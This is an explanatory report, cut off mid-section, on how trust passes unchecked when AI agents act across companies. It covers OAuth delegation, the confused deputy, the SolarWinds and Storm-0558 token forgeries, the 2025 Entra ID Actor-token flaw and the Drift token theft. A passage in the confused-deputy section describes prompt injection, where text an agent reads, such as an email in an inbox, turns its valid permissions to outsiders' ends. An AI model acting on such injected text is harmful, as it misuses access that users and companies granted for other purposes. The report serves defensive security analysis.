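# Transitive trust failures when AI agents act across organizational boundaries

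## How one company's agent comes to be trusted by another

In computer security, transitive trust means accepting a person or program because someone already trusted vouches for it, even if the accepting party has never checked it. Companies rely on this because none can check every person and program that asks for its data. It matters more now that many of those programs are agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. An agent often works inside systems that neither its maker nor its principal runs. The companies that run those systems usually let it in based on an approval that someone else gave, sometimes months earlier. If that approval was a mistake or has been stolen, the damage can reach companies that did nothing wrong.

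For example, an employee of company A might want help arranging meetings. She signs up for an agent from vendor B and lets it read her calendar, which company A keeps with cloud service C. The meetings involve travel, so B's agent hands part of the task to a booking agent from company D. Authority has now passed from the employee to B's agent and then to D's. This sequence is called a delegation chain, and each step is a hop. Company A has contracts with B and C but not with D, which it may never have heard of. Yet D's agent may end up reading A's calendar entries, including client names and meeting subjects.

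### How the cloud service knows the employee

Cloud service C must first establish that the person asking for the calendar is the employee. C could keep a password for every employee at company A, but most large companies would rather have their staff sign in once, at a service the company chooses. This service, the identity provider, checks who someone is and issues signed statements of that person's identity. C is then a relying party, meaning that it accepts the identity provider's statement instead of checking identity itself. This arrangement, in which one organization accepts identities that another vouches for, is called federated identity. Employees mostly know it as single sign-on.

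The statement is one kind of token, a digital credential that identifies its holder or specifies what the holder may do. The identity provider signs it by using a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a digital signature from the statement's exact contents. C can use the matching public key to check that a signature fits a statement, but not to make a new signature. If anyone changes a single character of the statement, the check fails. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed these contents, and C assumes that the signer was the identity provider. If a thief copies the private key, or if C's software accepts a key that it should not, an attacker can present a forged token, one that passes C's checks although the claimed issuer never issued it.

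C's checks also keep its customers' data separate. Company A's calendars are stored in a tenant, which is one customer organization's own area within a shared cloud service. Many tenants run on the same machines and code, so an error in how C reads tokens can affect all of them.

Many company sign-ins still use an older standard, the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML). The employee opens C in her browser, and C sends the browser to A's identity provider. The identity provider checks her password or security key and gives the browser a signed document called an assertion. The browser delivers the assertion to C, which checks the signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry time before opening a session.

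The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for connecting organizations' identity systems, most recently in *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Richer and colleagues (2025). Its chapter *Common Federation Requirements* requires, besides the exchange of signed statements, a trust agreement that sets the terms on which the organizations connect and a secure way for them to learn each other's identifiers and keys. The trust agreement may be a formal contract, but it may also be an informal choice by a user or, in some cases, a decision that the relying party makes alone from public information. A relying party may also store only the web address where an identity provider publishes its keys, and fetch whatever keys it finds there. NIST is stricter about personal identifiers, which a relying party must always consider together with the identity provider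 that issued them, because two providers can give the same identifier to different people.

### How the agent gets its permission

Authentication establishes who the employee is, while authorization determines what she, or software working for her, may do. A system can get one right and the other wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

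OAuth is the usual standard for authorizing outside software, and it underlies the screens that ask whether an app may access an account. Before OAuth, a user who wanted an outside program to read her calendar gave it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, and it gained far more access than it needed. To revoke one program's access, the user had to change the password, which revoked access for all the others too. A breach of any program exposed the password and all the data it protected.

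OAuth lets the employee give vendor B access to her calendar without sharing her password. B's agent sends her browser to C's authorization server, which issues tokens. The server checks who she is, if necessary through A's identity provider, and shows her what access the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the server issues a short code, which B exchanges for an access token, usually along with proof of its identity. B's agent attaches the token to each request for calendar entries, and C's calendar server checks it before responding.

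The employee's click is a consent grant, meaning a user's or administrator's approval for an outside application to use an account through tokens. A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. A single click can grant a narrow scope, such as reading one calendar, or a broad one, such as reading and deleting everything in a mailbox. Every service defines its own scopes. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) notes that scopes have no central registry and that their values are meant for programs, not for display to users. The employee therefore sees whatever description C chose to write.

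An administrator at company A can often approve B's agent for the whole tenant, so the consent grant covers the calendars of people who never saw the consent screen. When companies share identity data, NIST similarly expects the organization to consent on behalf of all its users by keeping a list of approved services.

Access tokens usually expire quickly. C may also issue a refresh token so that the agent can carry on after that. B sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, to get new access tokens. According to Hardt, these can have the same scope as before or a narrower one. Refresh tokens can last much longer than access tokens, and B may have to store one for every user who has consented. A vendor with many customers therefore ends up holding many credentials for other companies' systems.

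Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Jones and Hardt describe four dangers. An attacker may make up or alter a token, read sensitive details inside it, use it at a server it was not meant for, or use it a second time. Signatures protect well against made-up and altered tokens but do little about theft, because C did issue the stolen token and the employee did consent. Until the token expires, the main remedy is revocation, which means cancelling a token or grant early, and somebody has to notice the theft first. In 2025, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, deprecated some of the original ways of using OAuth as insecure or less secure than the alternatives.

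### Acting as the employee or on her behalf

When B's agent reads the calendar, C has to record somebody as the reader. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, so C cannot tell the agent from the employee, though the token may still be limited in scope or time. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the employee and the agent acting for her.

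Whether an agent uses impersonation or delegation affects how easily an incident can be investigated. Suppose B's agent copies a year of calendar entries from C. Under impersonation, C's log records the employee as having copied them, and an investigator may spend days on the wrong suspect. Under delegation, the log can record that B's agent did it with the employee's authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services' logs today often don't distinguish an agent's requests from the user's own, and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation throughout.

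The hop to company D makes this harder. B's agent could simply pass its own token to D's agent. C would accept it, because it is a bearer token, but could not tell D from B. It would be better for B to ask C's authorization server for a new token that allows only what D needs. This would follow the rule of attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. The standard by Jones and colleagues provides for such exchanges and allows the new token to be narrower. But it does not require a particular trust model or tie the new token closely to the old one. If the employee later cancels B's access, D's token may keep working unless someone has built a way to relay the cancellation.

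South argues that to judge the request properly, C would have to verify the whole path back to the employee, not just the last agent in it. Standards for this are still unsettled. McGuinness (2026) finds in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. Several newer token formats are meant to record each hop.

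### Why trust does not pass along by itself

If C serves D's agent, company A is in practice exposed to D, whether or not A has agreed to trust D. *Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, gives the usual definition (if A trusts B and B trusts C, A trusts C) and adds that A often does not know this. It describes single sign-on as the new name for transitive trust.

According to an old argument in the security literature, it does not follow that A *should* trust D. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, consider businesses that share data across organizational boundaries. They object to any account of trust under which one party can add to another's trust assumptions without the other's consent or even knowledge. A company whose assumptions can be extended this way cannot limit its trust. Christianson (2013) develops the argument at length in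 *Living in an Impossible World*.

One argument against treating trust as transitive starts from the idea that trust is a substitute for knowledge. Alice trusts Bob about things she cannot check, so trusting him always exposes her to some risk. If trust were transitive, she would also be trusting anyone Bob decided to trust, even Rob, whom she believes to be an attacker. She could not list her risks, because Bob might not tell her whom he trusts.

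Christianson also gives an everyday example in which nobody lies. Bob gets excellent service at Carol's garage, so when Alice asks him to recommend a garage, he recommends Carol's. But Carol took such good care of Bob's car because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Similarly, company D might take great care with vendor B, which sends it a lot of business, and less care with company A.

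The formal part of the paper presents a failed attempt to prove that trust is transitive. "Alice trusts Bob about X" here means that if Alice believes Bob says X, then Alice believes X. Suppose Bob trusts Carol about X, and Carol tells Alice X. Alice might reason that if Bob knew what she knows, he would know that Carol says X. Since Bob trusts Carol, he would then believe X. Since Alice trusts Bob's competence about X, she might conclude that she should believe it too.

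This argument goes wrong in its first step. The fact that Carol said X to Alice does not mean Bob would believe that Carol says X to him. One sign of the mistake is that the argument never uses the assumption that Bob is honest, so it would work just as well if he were a liar.

In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps the backup key to Bob's presence in the cloud. While Bob is offline, Carol faces a shutdown and must either publish the key, so that Bob can still use it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can. Bob's security policy, which Alice has not seen, determines which she does. Carol gives Alice a message for Bob that appears to contain his key, but Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed it. Alice has been deceived, yet Bob did not betray her trust, because he never said anything to her. Similarly, D may have promised B to delete calendar entries after each booking,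 under terms that A has never seen. A cannot infer from B's confidence in D what D will do with A's data.

Christianson accepts that reliance passes along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. A therefore suffers if D fails, whatever anyone calls the relationship. The distinction still matters in practice, because reliance need not involve trust where Alice can check the result. If D only had to produce a travel booking, A could inspect the booking. It is much harder for A to find out whether D kept a copy of the calendar, so in this case A is exposed to D without having any reason of its own to trust D.

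Organizations can also agree to pass trust along, and many do. NIST describes federation authorities, which vet identity providers and relying parties. A relying party can decide in advance to accept every identity provider that the authority approves, including ones that join later. One authority can also build on the vetting of two others. The relying party has at least chosen the authority and can read its rules. However, where an intermediary passes sign-ins from one organization to another, NIST rates the whole path at the level of its weakest connection, and an attacker who compromises the intermediary doesn't need to attack either organization. In the calendar example, no authority has vetted D, though B may have.

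### The confused deputy

An intermediary can use its authority for the wrong party even if everyone in the chain is honest and every token is genuine. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote the billing information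 and it was lost.

The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which it was using for a given task. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy favors capabilities, single objects that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer can then direct output to a file only by giving the compiler a capability for it.

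Vendor B's agent is in the compiler's position, and it may serve hundreds of customers. It holds the employee's permission to read her calendar, other customers' permissions for their accounts, and B's own access to B's systems. A request from D's agent, or a line of text in a meeting invitation, could lead it to use one of these permissions for a purpose that whoever granted it never intended. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads changes what it does, as a form of the confused deputy problem. Their example is an email inbox that an agent may have permission to read and that outsiders can send text to. Checking the agent's token does not prevent this, because the token is valid and the right agent is presenting it.

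### Long chains and shared vendors

Suppose that access to the employee's calendar depends on four links: A's identity provider, cloud service C, vendor B and company D. Suppose also that each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in any year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that all four get through the year safely is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, which leaves about a 7.8% chance that the chain fails. The chain is therefore nearly four times as likely to fail as any one link, whereas *Transitive Trust* equates the security of a trust graph with that of its weakest link.

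Now suppose that vendor B has 700 customers and the same 2% risk, and that a break-in at B exposes all of them. The expected number of affected customers is 700 × 0.02, or 14 a year. It would also be 14 if each customer had a separate vendor with its own independent 2% risk. But the two situations are very different:

| | 700 separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected customers affected per year | 14 | 14 |
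| Chance of a year with no one affected | about 1 in 1.4 million | 98% |
| Chance of a year with all 700 affected | practically zero | 2% |

Each customer's risk is 2% a year whether customers use separate vendors or share one, so no customer can see the difference in its own figures. With separate vendors, between 7 and 21 customers would be affected in most years. With a shared vendor, no customers are affected for a long time and then all of them are affected at once, as in the 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, a sales chat agent. The chance of at least one such event over ten years is about 18%.

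The assumption of independence is unrealistic for the chain too. The four companies may use the same cloud provider or software library, and a thief who gets into one of them may find tokens there that open the next. With four links at 2% each, the chance that at least one fails is 7.8% if they are independent, can never exceed 8%, and would be only 2% if all four always failed together. But assuming independence badly understates the chance of several failures at the same time. Four independent links would all fail in the same year about once in six million years, while four that share a weak point could do so once in fifty years.

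### What agents change

Everything so far also applies to an ordinary calendar app, but agents rely more heavily on the same arrangements, partly because they need more grants. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget toward whatever gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of requests within seconds to pause campaigns and move funds. No one can approve each of these individually, and people shown constant approval screens start to click yes without reading.

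The alternative is to approve more access in advance, which leads to broader scopes. An ordinary app's developers can list the permissions it needs. But when an agent is supposed to handle whatever comes up, nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will need, so people are tempted to grant everything that might be useful. South acknowledges that this conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task requires.

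Agents also make choices at run time that developers used to make at design time. When the employee clicks a button in an ordinary app, the click shows fairly clearly what she wanted. An agent may instead get a forwarded email thread and an instruction to sort it out, and has to infer both the task and the limits of its authority. It may also choose its tools as it goes. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Many of these tools may have few users, but the count gives an idea of how many an agent could connect to. Because agents make these choices as they work, Surapani and colleagues want systems to decide whether to authorize each action, instead of relying on a broad approval at the start.

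Finally, an agent can find partners that nobody has a contract with. B's agent might find D's booking service in a public registry and send it calendar entries a moment later. South notes that D's service has no existing relationship with the agent, and the employee has no basis for trusting D. The service may also not know who is behind the agent, because some services let any program register itself automatically and receive credentials without linking it to an accountable developer or company.

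Overall, South considers existing OAuth methods effective when an agent stays within one organization's systems and its user is present, but says they may fall short when the agent crosses into other organizations or works unattended. This is expert judgment rather than measurement, but it fits how the standards work, because the same administrators control the identity provider, the scopes and the list of approved tools inside one company. When an agent discovers a new partner along the way, South suggests that it pause and ask for approval on a device the user trusts. That would at least tell the employee that D exists, but it would add to the many requests she already gets, and she knows nothing about the company she would be approving.

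## Forged tokens: SolarWinds in 2020, Microsoft's stolen key in 2023 and the Entra ID flaw of 2025

An AI agent gets into another company's system because that system accepts its token. Attackers forged tokens to get into systems in 2020 and 2023, and in 2025 a security researcher found another way to forge them, apparently before any attacker had. None of these cases involved AI agents, but agents depend on the same identity providers and checks as people, and someone who can forge tokens can reach whatever an agent could reach.

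### SolarWinds: forging sign-ins with the victim's own key

In December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that intruders had been breaking into government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and other companies since at least March. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) identifies SolarWinds's network management program, Orion, as one way the intruders got in. They added malicious code to Orion before its release, so customers received the code with SolarWinds's genuine signature. Administrators commonly give Orion wide privileges over their networks, so an intruder who controlled it could get much further into them.

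The intruders then went after the victims' identity providers, which many organizations ran on their own machines to sign staff in to outside cloud services. With administrator rights, the intruders obtained the key that signed SAML assertions and used it to forge their own. CISA calls the results "unauthorized but valid tokens". Services that trusted the victim's sign-ins accepted these tokens, and CISA says such services commonly include hosted email, file storage, travel systems and timecard systems. Microsoft explained that the intruders could impersonate any of the organization's existing users, including highly privileged ones.

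If this happened to company A in the calendar example, cloud service C would have little chance of noticing. The intruder would forge an assertion that the employee had just signed in, perhaps with a security key, and it would pass all of C's usual checks. The employee's password and security key wouldn't help, because the identity provider checks those before it signs an assertion, and the intruder bypasses the identity provider.

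The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) that the security of federated identity depends directly on trust in the machines that authenticate people, assign their privileges and sign their tokens. It therefore did not attribute the forgeries to a flaw in SAML or in the design of federated identity. The NSA was right, but this means that the safety of A's data at C depends on a machine that C does not run and cannot inspect. Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes a longer version of the advisory, in which the agency warned that many other groups, not only those working for governments, could be using the same method.

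The intruders also used methods that did not require a stolen key. Microsoft reported that they had added new trusted issuers to victims' existing arrangements, and CISA believed it had seen this in one of its own cases. Sign-ins could then happen entirely outside the victim's known systems, where the victim might not see them. In addition, the intruders attached new credentials to applications that already had access to a victim's cloud tenant. Such applications use their access without a person present, as an unattended AI agent would, and CISA found that the intruders could reach data through them while leaving little evidence.

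In principle, comparing the victim's identity provider records with the cloud service's records could have exposed the forged tokens, because only genuine tokens have a matching sign-in at the identity provider. But CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, a companion alert from January 2021, notes that the forged claims reached service providers without anyone checking them against the identity provider. Microsoft kept cloud audit records for 90 days under its standard licenses and for a year under a more expensive one, and upgrading did not restore older records. An organization on a standard license that started looking in mid-December could see back only to mid-September, about six months after the first known intrusions.

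Removing the malicious version of Orion did not necessarily remove the intruders. CISA was investigating cases of the same SAML token abuse in which it had found no compromised copy of Orion. In some intrusions the attackers had guessed passwords or found poorly protected administrator credentials. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* describes the campaign both as an attack on SolarWinds's software and as "widespread abuse of commonly used authentication mechanisms". CISA advised organizations that found such abuse to treat their whole identity system as compromised and rebuild it. They also had to plan the work over separate channels, because the intruders had been targeting the email of IT and incident response staff.

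### Storm-0558: a consumer key that opened government mail

With a key stolen in 2020, an intruder could forge sign-ins for the organization it was stolen from. The key in the 2023 case was Microsoft's own, and it worked for almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service for organizations. Microsoft calls the attackers Storm-0558, and investigators believe they were spying for the Chinese government. The fullest public account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts that reviewed major cyber incidents.

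In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China R. Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. Outside the United States, the group reached four foreign government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

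The attackers could have taken much more. Microsoft believes they limited themselves, weighing the information they wanted against the risk of detection. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of how far the forged tokens could reach. The Board notes that the key could also have given access to other applications that accept Microsoft sign-ins, including some made by other companies, if their software had the same flaw as Exchange Online or was designed to accept consumer accounts.

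### The missing check

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumers' personal accounts and another, now called Entra ID, for organizations. Each has its own signing keys, and a token signed with a consumer key should never have given access to an organization's mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the mistake to September 2018. Customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, so Microsoft began publishing both systems' keys in one place.

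After that, a program that received a token had to check both that the signature matched one of the published keys and that the key belonged to the right system for the account. Microsoft explained the second check in its documentation, but the software library it gave developers performed only the first. When the mail system switched to the shared list of keys in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did all the necessary checking and added no checks themselves. From then on, Exchange Online would accept a token signed with a consumer key for access to an organization's mailbox.

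It was as if a bank teller had matched the signature on a check to one in the bank's files without making sure it was the account holder's. The reasoning behind NIST's rule on personal identifiers also applies to keys. A key is valid only for the accounts its owner is entitled to vouch for, and verifying the signature cannot show which accounts those are.

The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed this because it had trouble strengthening the consumer system. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process, and had no automatic warning for old keys. Its system for organizations already replaced keys automatically. Microsoft planned to make the consumer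 system do the same, but still hadn't done so in 2023.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, the team noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day, an alert the team had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used a log of mailbox access, which let the team compare applications' activity with their normal behavior. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had been wrong before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By June 19 it had found that the attackers had entered six accounts, including those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. The total at the department eventually reached 13.

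From the outside, a forged token is hard to tell from a stolen one. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had used stolen credentials or compromised devices, which are much more common. It did not realize until June 26 that someone was signing tokens outside its identity system. The mistake also delayed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which followed Microsoft's initial advice and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices in case the attackers had stolen tokens from them.

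The dates in the Board's account are not quite consistent. The Board writes that Microsoft disabled the stolen key on June 24, two days before Microsoft worked out that someone was forging tokens with it. Disabling the key made the investigation easier. No legitimate system was signing with it any more, so any token with its signature had to be a forgery, and Microsoft could search its records for such tokens.

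The State Department could write its alert only because it had paid for a premium license that included the mailbox log. Few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that attackers had been in its mail. Microsoft first dated the access to June 21, but logs it provided later showed that the access had begun by June 6. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for Commerce, but nobody had collected the earlier data. Commerce also asked for the internal logs Microsoft had used in its investigation, but received only parts of them. British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the British victims had no detailed logs either.

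State needed the log, but buying it would not have been enough. The log is very large, few organizations study it in detail, and State had spent three years learning what unusual access to its mailboxes looked like. The Board recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers those records at no extra charge. It noted that Microsoft had until recently sold such logging as part of a paid package.

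Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon received an email advising him to change his password and thought it looked suspicious, so he changed the password without using the link. About a month later, he learned from the FBI that attackers had been in his personal email. The advice to change his password didn't address the attack, since an attacker who can forge tokens doesn't need a password.

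### The unexplained theft

Nobody has established publicly how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, from an insider stealing the key when it was created to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. In September 2023 it announced what it called the most probable explanation. According to this account, a computer in the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of its memory, that mistakenly included the key. Microsoft then moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 found it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

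Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realized that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave its protected environment and that the attackers had reached the key through the engineer's account.

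That account is itself an example of trust passed along unchecked. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued the engineer corporate credentials, which let the compromised device onto its network. It has no direct evidence, however, that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, and without knowing how the key was stolen, it cannot be sure that it has closed the way in. It is also unknown whether the group took other keys. The Board considered the uncertainty serious in its own right.

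### The Board's findings and Microsoft's response

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable by itself, but based its conclusion on their number: the old key, the missing check, the failure to detect the theft, the compromised device from the acquisition and the months Microsoft took to correct a public statement. Microsoft had argued that the errors in that statement were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers had relied on the statement to judge their own risk.

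The comparison with other cloud companies is probably the strongest part of the case. After attacks on Google and other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system to record, as far as possible, every credential when it is issued. It can then check whether a credential presented to it is one of its own. Oracle's cloud service requires a separate pair of keys for each customer. Amazon's requires each request to have a signature that authorizes only that action. The Board found that one or more major cloud companies already used every practice it recommended, so Microsoft could not easily argue that the practices were impractical.

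Microsoft cooperated fully with the review. Soon after the attack, one of its executives said, "The accountability starts right here at Microsoft," Computer Weekly reported. The company fixed the library and the mail system, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it launched a wider program of security reforms, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft had made a significant effort to deal with its outdated technology and improve its basic security.

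### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

In July 2025, more than a year and a half into the Secure Future Initiative, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could act as any user in almost any organization's Entra ID tenant. He used a token that Entra ID had issued and signed for his own test tenant, so he did not need a stolen key.

Microsoft's services sometimes need to act on a user's behalf when they call one another. Exchange, for example, may need to create a group in an organization's directory at a user's request. For this, Microsoft used internal credentials called Actor tokens, which it had never publicly documented. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that Entra ID signed the part of the token that identified the service. The service then added the name of the user it was acting for, and nobody signed that part. With one such token, the service could act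 as any user for 24 hours.

That arrangement gives a service a great deal of power even when everything works as intended. It became dangerous to other organizations because an older interface to Entra ID, the Azure AD Graph API, did not properly check that the Actor token came from the same tenant as the user it was supposed to act for. Mollema could therefore use a token from his own tenant to act as a Global Admin, an administrator with full control, in any other tenant. He could not test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, so those may have been exceptions.

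The victim could not have prevented this. Actor tokens were not subject to the policies organizations use to restrict sign-ins, and nobody could revoke one before it expired. Microsoft kept no log of issuing them, and reading a tenant's directory through the old interface left no record for the tenant's owner. Changes made by an attacker would usually appear in the audit log, but most administrators would think a legitimate colleague had made them.

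Mollema also pointed out that tenants are connected through guest accounts. Organizations often invite people from other companies as guests, and a guest account keeps a link to the person's home tenant. He thought an attacker could have followed these links from one organization to the next and quickly reached a large share of all tenants. He did not test this, and tried the individual steps only in his own tenants.

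No known breach is connected with the Entra ID flaw, which a researcher, Mollema, reported to Microsoft on July 14, 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on July 17 and confirmed on July 23 that it had resolved the problem. On August 6 it restricted the use of Actor tokens with the old interface to its own internal services. It listed the flaw publicly as CVE-2025-55241 on September 4, in what The Stack called a "bare-bones" security note. Mollema published his full account on September 17. He writes that Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, and ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* also reports that nobody appears to have exploited it.

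That is reassuring, but it depends on Microsoft's word. If an attacker had only read data, the victims would have no records of their own to check Microsoft's account against. The flaw's seriousness is hardly in dispute. Press reports put its severity at 9 or 10 out of 10, and TechSpot's *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants* quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, who called it the most impactful vulnerability one can find in an identity provider.

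Microsoft fixed the flaw in three days, which is fast for a system of this size, and Mollema thanks its security staff for acting on his report at once and searching for similar problems elsewhere. But he also thinks Actor tokens should never have existed, and he complains that Microsoft has not revealed how many of its services still use them. Practical 365 found it sobering that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative.

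### What a valid signature leaves open for agents

Suppose cloud service C gets a request from vendor B's agent, with a token indicating that the agent acts for an employee of company A. C needs more than a valid signature on the token to verify this.

| Question about the token | Where it went wrong | Who is able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signature fit a known key? | Nowhere: the signatures in all three cases were valid | The service that receives it |
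| May the owner of this key vouch for this account? | Storm-0558 | The service that receives it |
| Does it come from the tenant whose data it would open? | Entra ID flaw | The service that receives it |
| Did the issuer really issue it? | SolarWinds, Storm-0558 | Whoever has the issuer's records |

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer was entitled to speak for company A. C also needs a reliable list of who may vouch for whom, and must consult it every time. In 2023 Microsoft's mail developers had only two issuers to keep apart, both belonging to their own company, and they still missed the check. Agents may involve many more issuers. A token that records a whole delegation chain might name the employee, B's agent and company D's agent, each vouched for by a different issuer, and C would have to check every issuer correctly.

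The 2025 flaw is especially relevant to agent vendors that serve many customers. Their software holds its own credential and specifies to other services which user it is working for, much as Exchange did. If those services check only that the credential is genuine, a mistake by the vendor or an attack by a malicious customer could expose the data of all the other customers. The remedy is to tie the credential to one tenant and reject it anywhere else.

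Checking whether the issuer actually issued a token is harder. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record each token when they issue it and look it up when it is used, as Google does. That would have exposed Storm-0558's forgeries at once. But the Board adds that outside services relying on a cloud company's identity provider cannot use this method, because the records stay with the issuer. The protection therefore stops at the boundary between companies, which agents cross. Even if C could ask the issuer about every token, this would be less useful in a case like SolarWinds, where intruders had administrator rights over the victim's systems and might have been able to alter the records.

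Limiting the damage from a lost key can still help across company boundaries. The Board suggests giving each customer a separate key and replacing keys automatically, for example every month. A thief would then have a few weeks' access to one organization. The key that Storm-0558 used was seven years old and could open the mail of nearly all customers. According to Biometric Update, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), warns that a stolen signing key may produce tokens that look valid to every system that trusts the key, and stresses limits on how widely each key is trusted. The consultancy KPMG expects further guidance specifically for AI agents.

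Victims can also watch for unusual behavior, which is how the State Department caught Storm-0558. This will probably be harder with agents. In 2020 CISA gave the example of a human resources account opening a database of cyber threats, which nobody in that department has a reason to do. Normal behavior is much less clear for an agent that takes on a different task every hour and picks its own tools. An agent with one narrow job is easier to watch, which is a security reason to give agents narrow jobs even where a general one would be more convenient.

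None of this lets company A find out how well its identity provider, or an agent vendor, protects its keys. A can ask for a contract that requires logs and prompt warnings. But the Cyber Safety Review Board had Microsoft's full cooperation for months and still could not learn how the attackers obtained the key, and an ordinary customer would have much less information.

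## Stolen consent tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025 and its successors

In August 2025, attackers used genuine tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service where businesses keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Similar thefts followed in November 2025 and June 2026 through two other vendors, Gainsight and Klue. In the calendar example, this would be like someone breaking into vendor B and taking every customer's token for cloud service C.

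### How the tokens left Drift

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and find likely buyers. An administrator could connect it to the company's Salesforce account by signing in once and approving the connection. Salesloft, Drift's owner, then stored the resulting tokens, along with tokens for email and other services customers had connected.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate the theft. According to the findings on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, between March and June 2025 an intruder downloaded code from the company's GitHub account, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had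 let the intruder reach the tokens of any organization connected to Drift.

Salesloft has not made public how the intruder got into GitHub, a gap CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025. The summary of Mandiant's completed investigation doesn't explain it either, but it dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. The intrusion therefore began more than four months before the first known use of the tokens.

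### Ten days in August

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's August 26 advisory on the campaign, reports that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. In that time they exported large volumes of data from many Salesforce customers.

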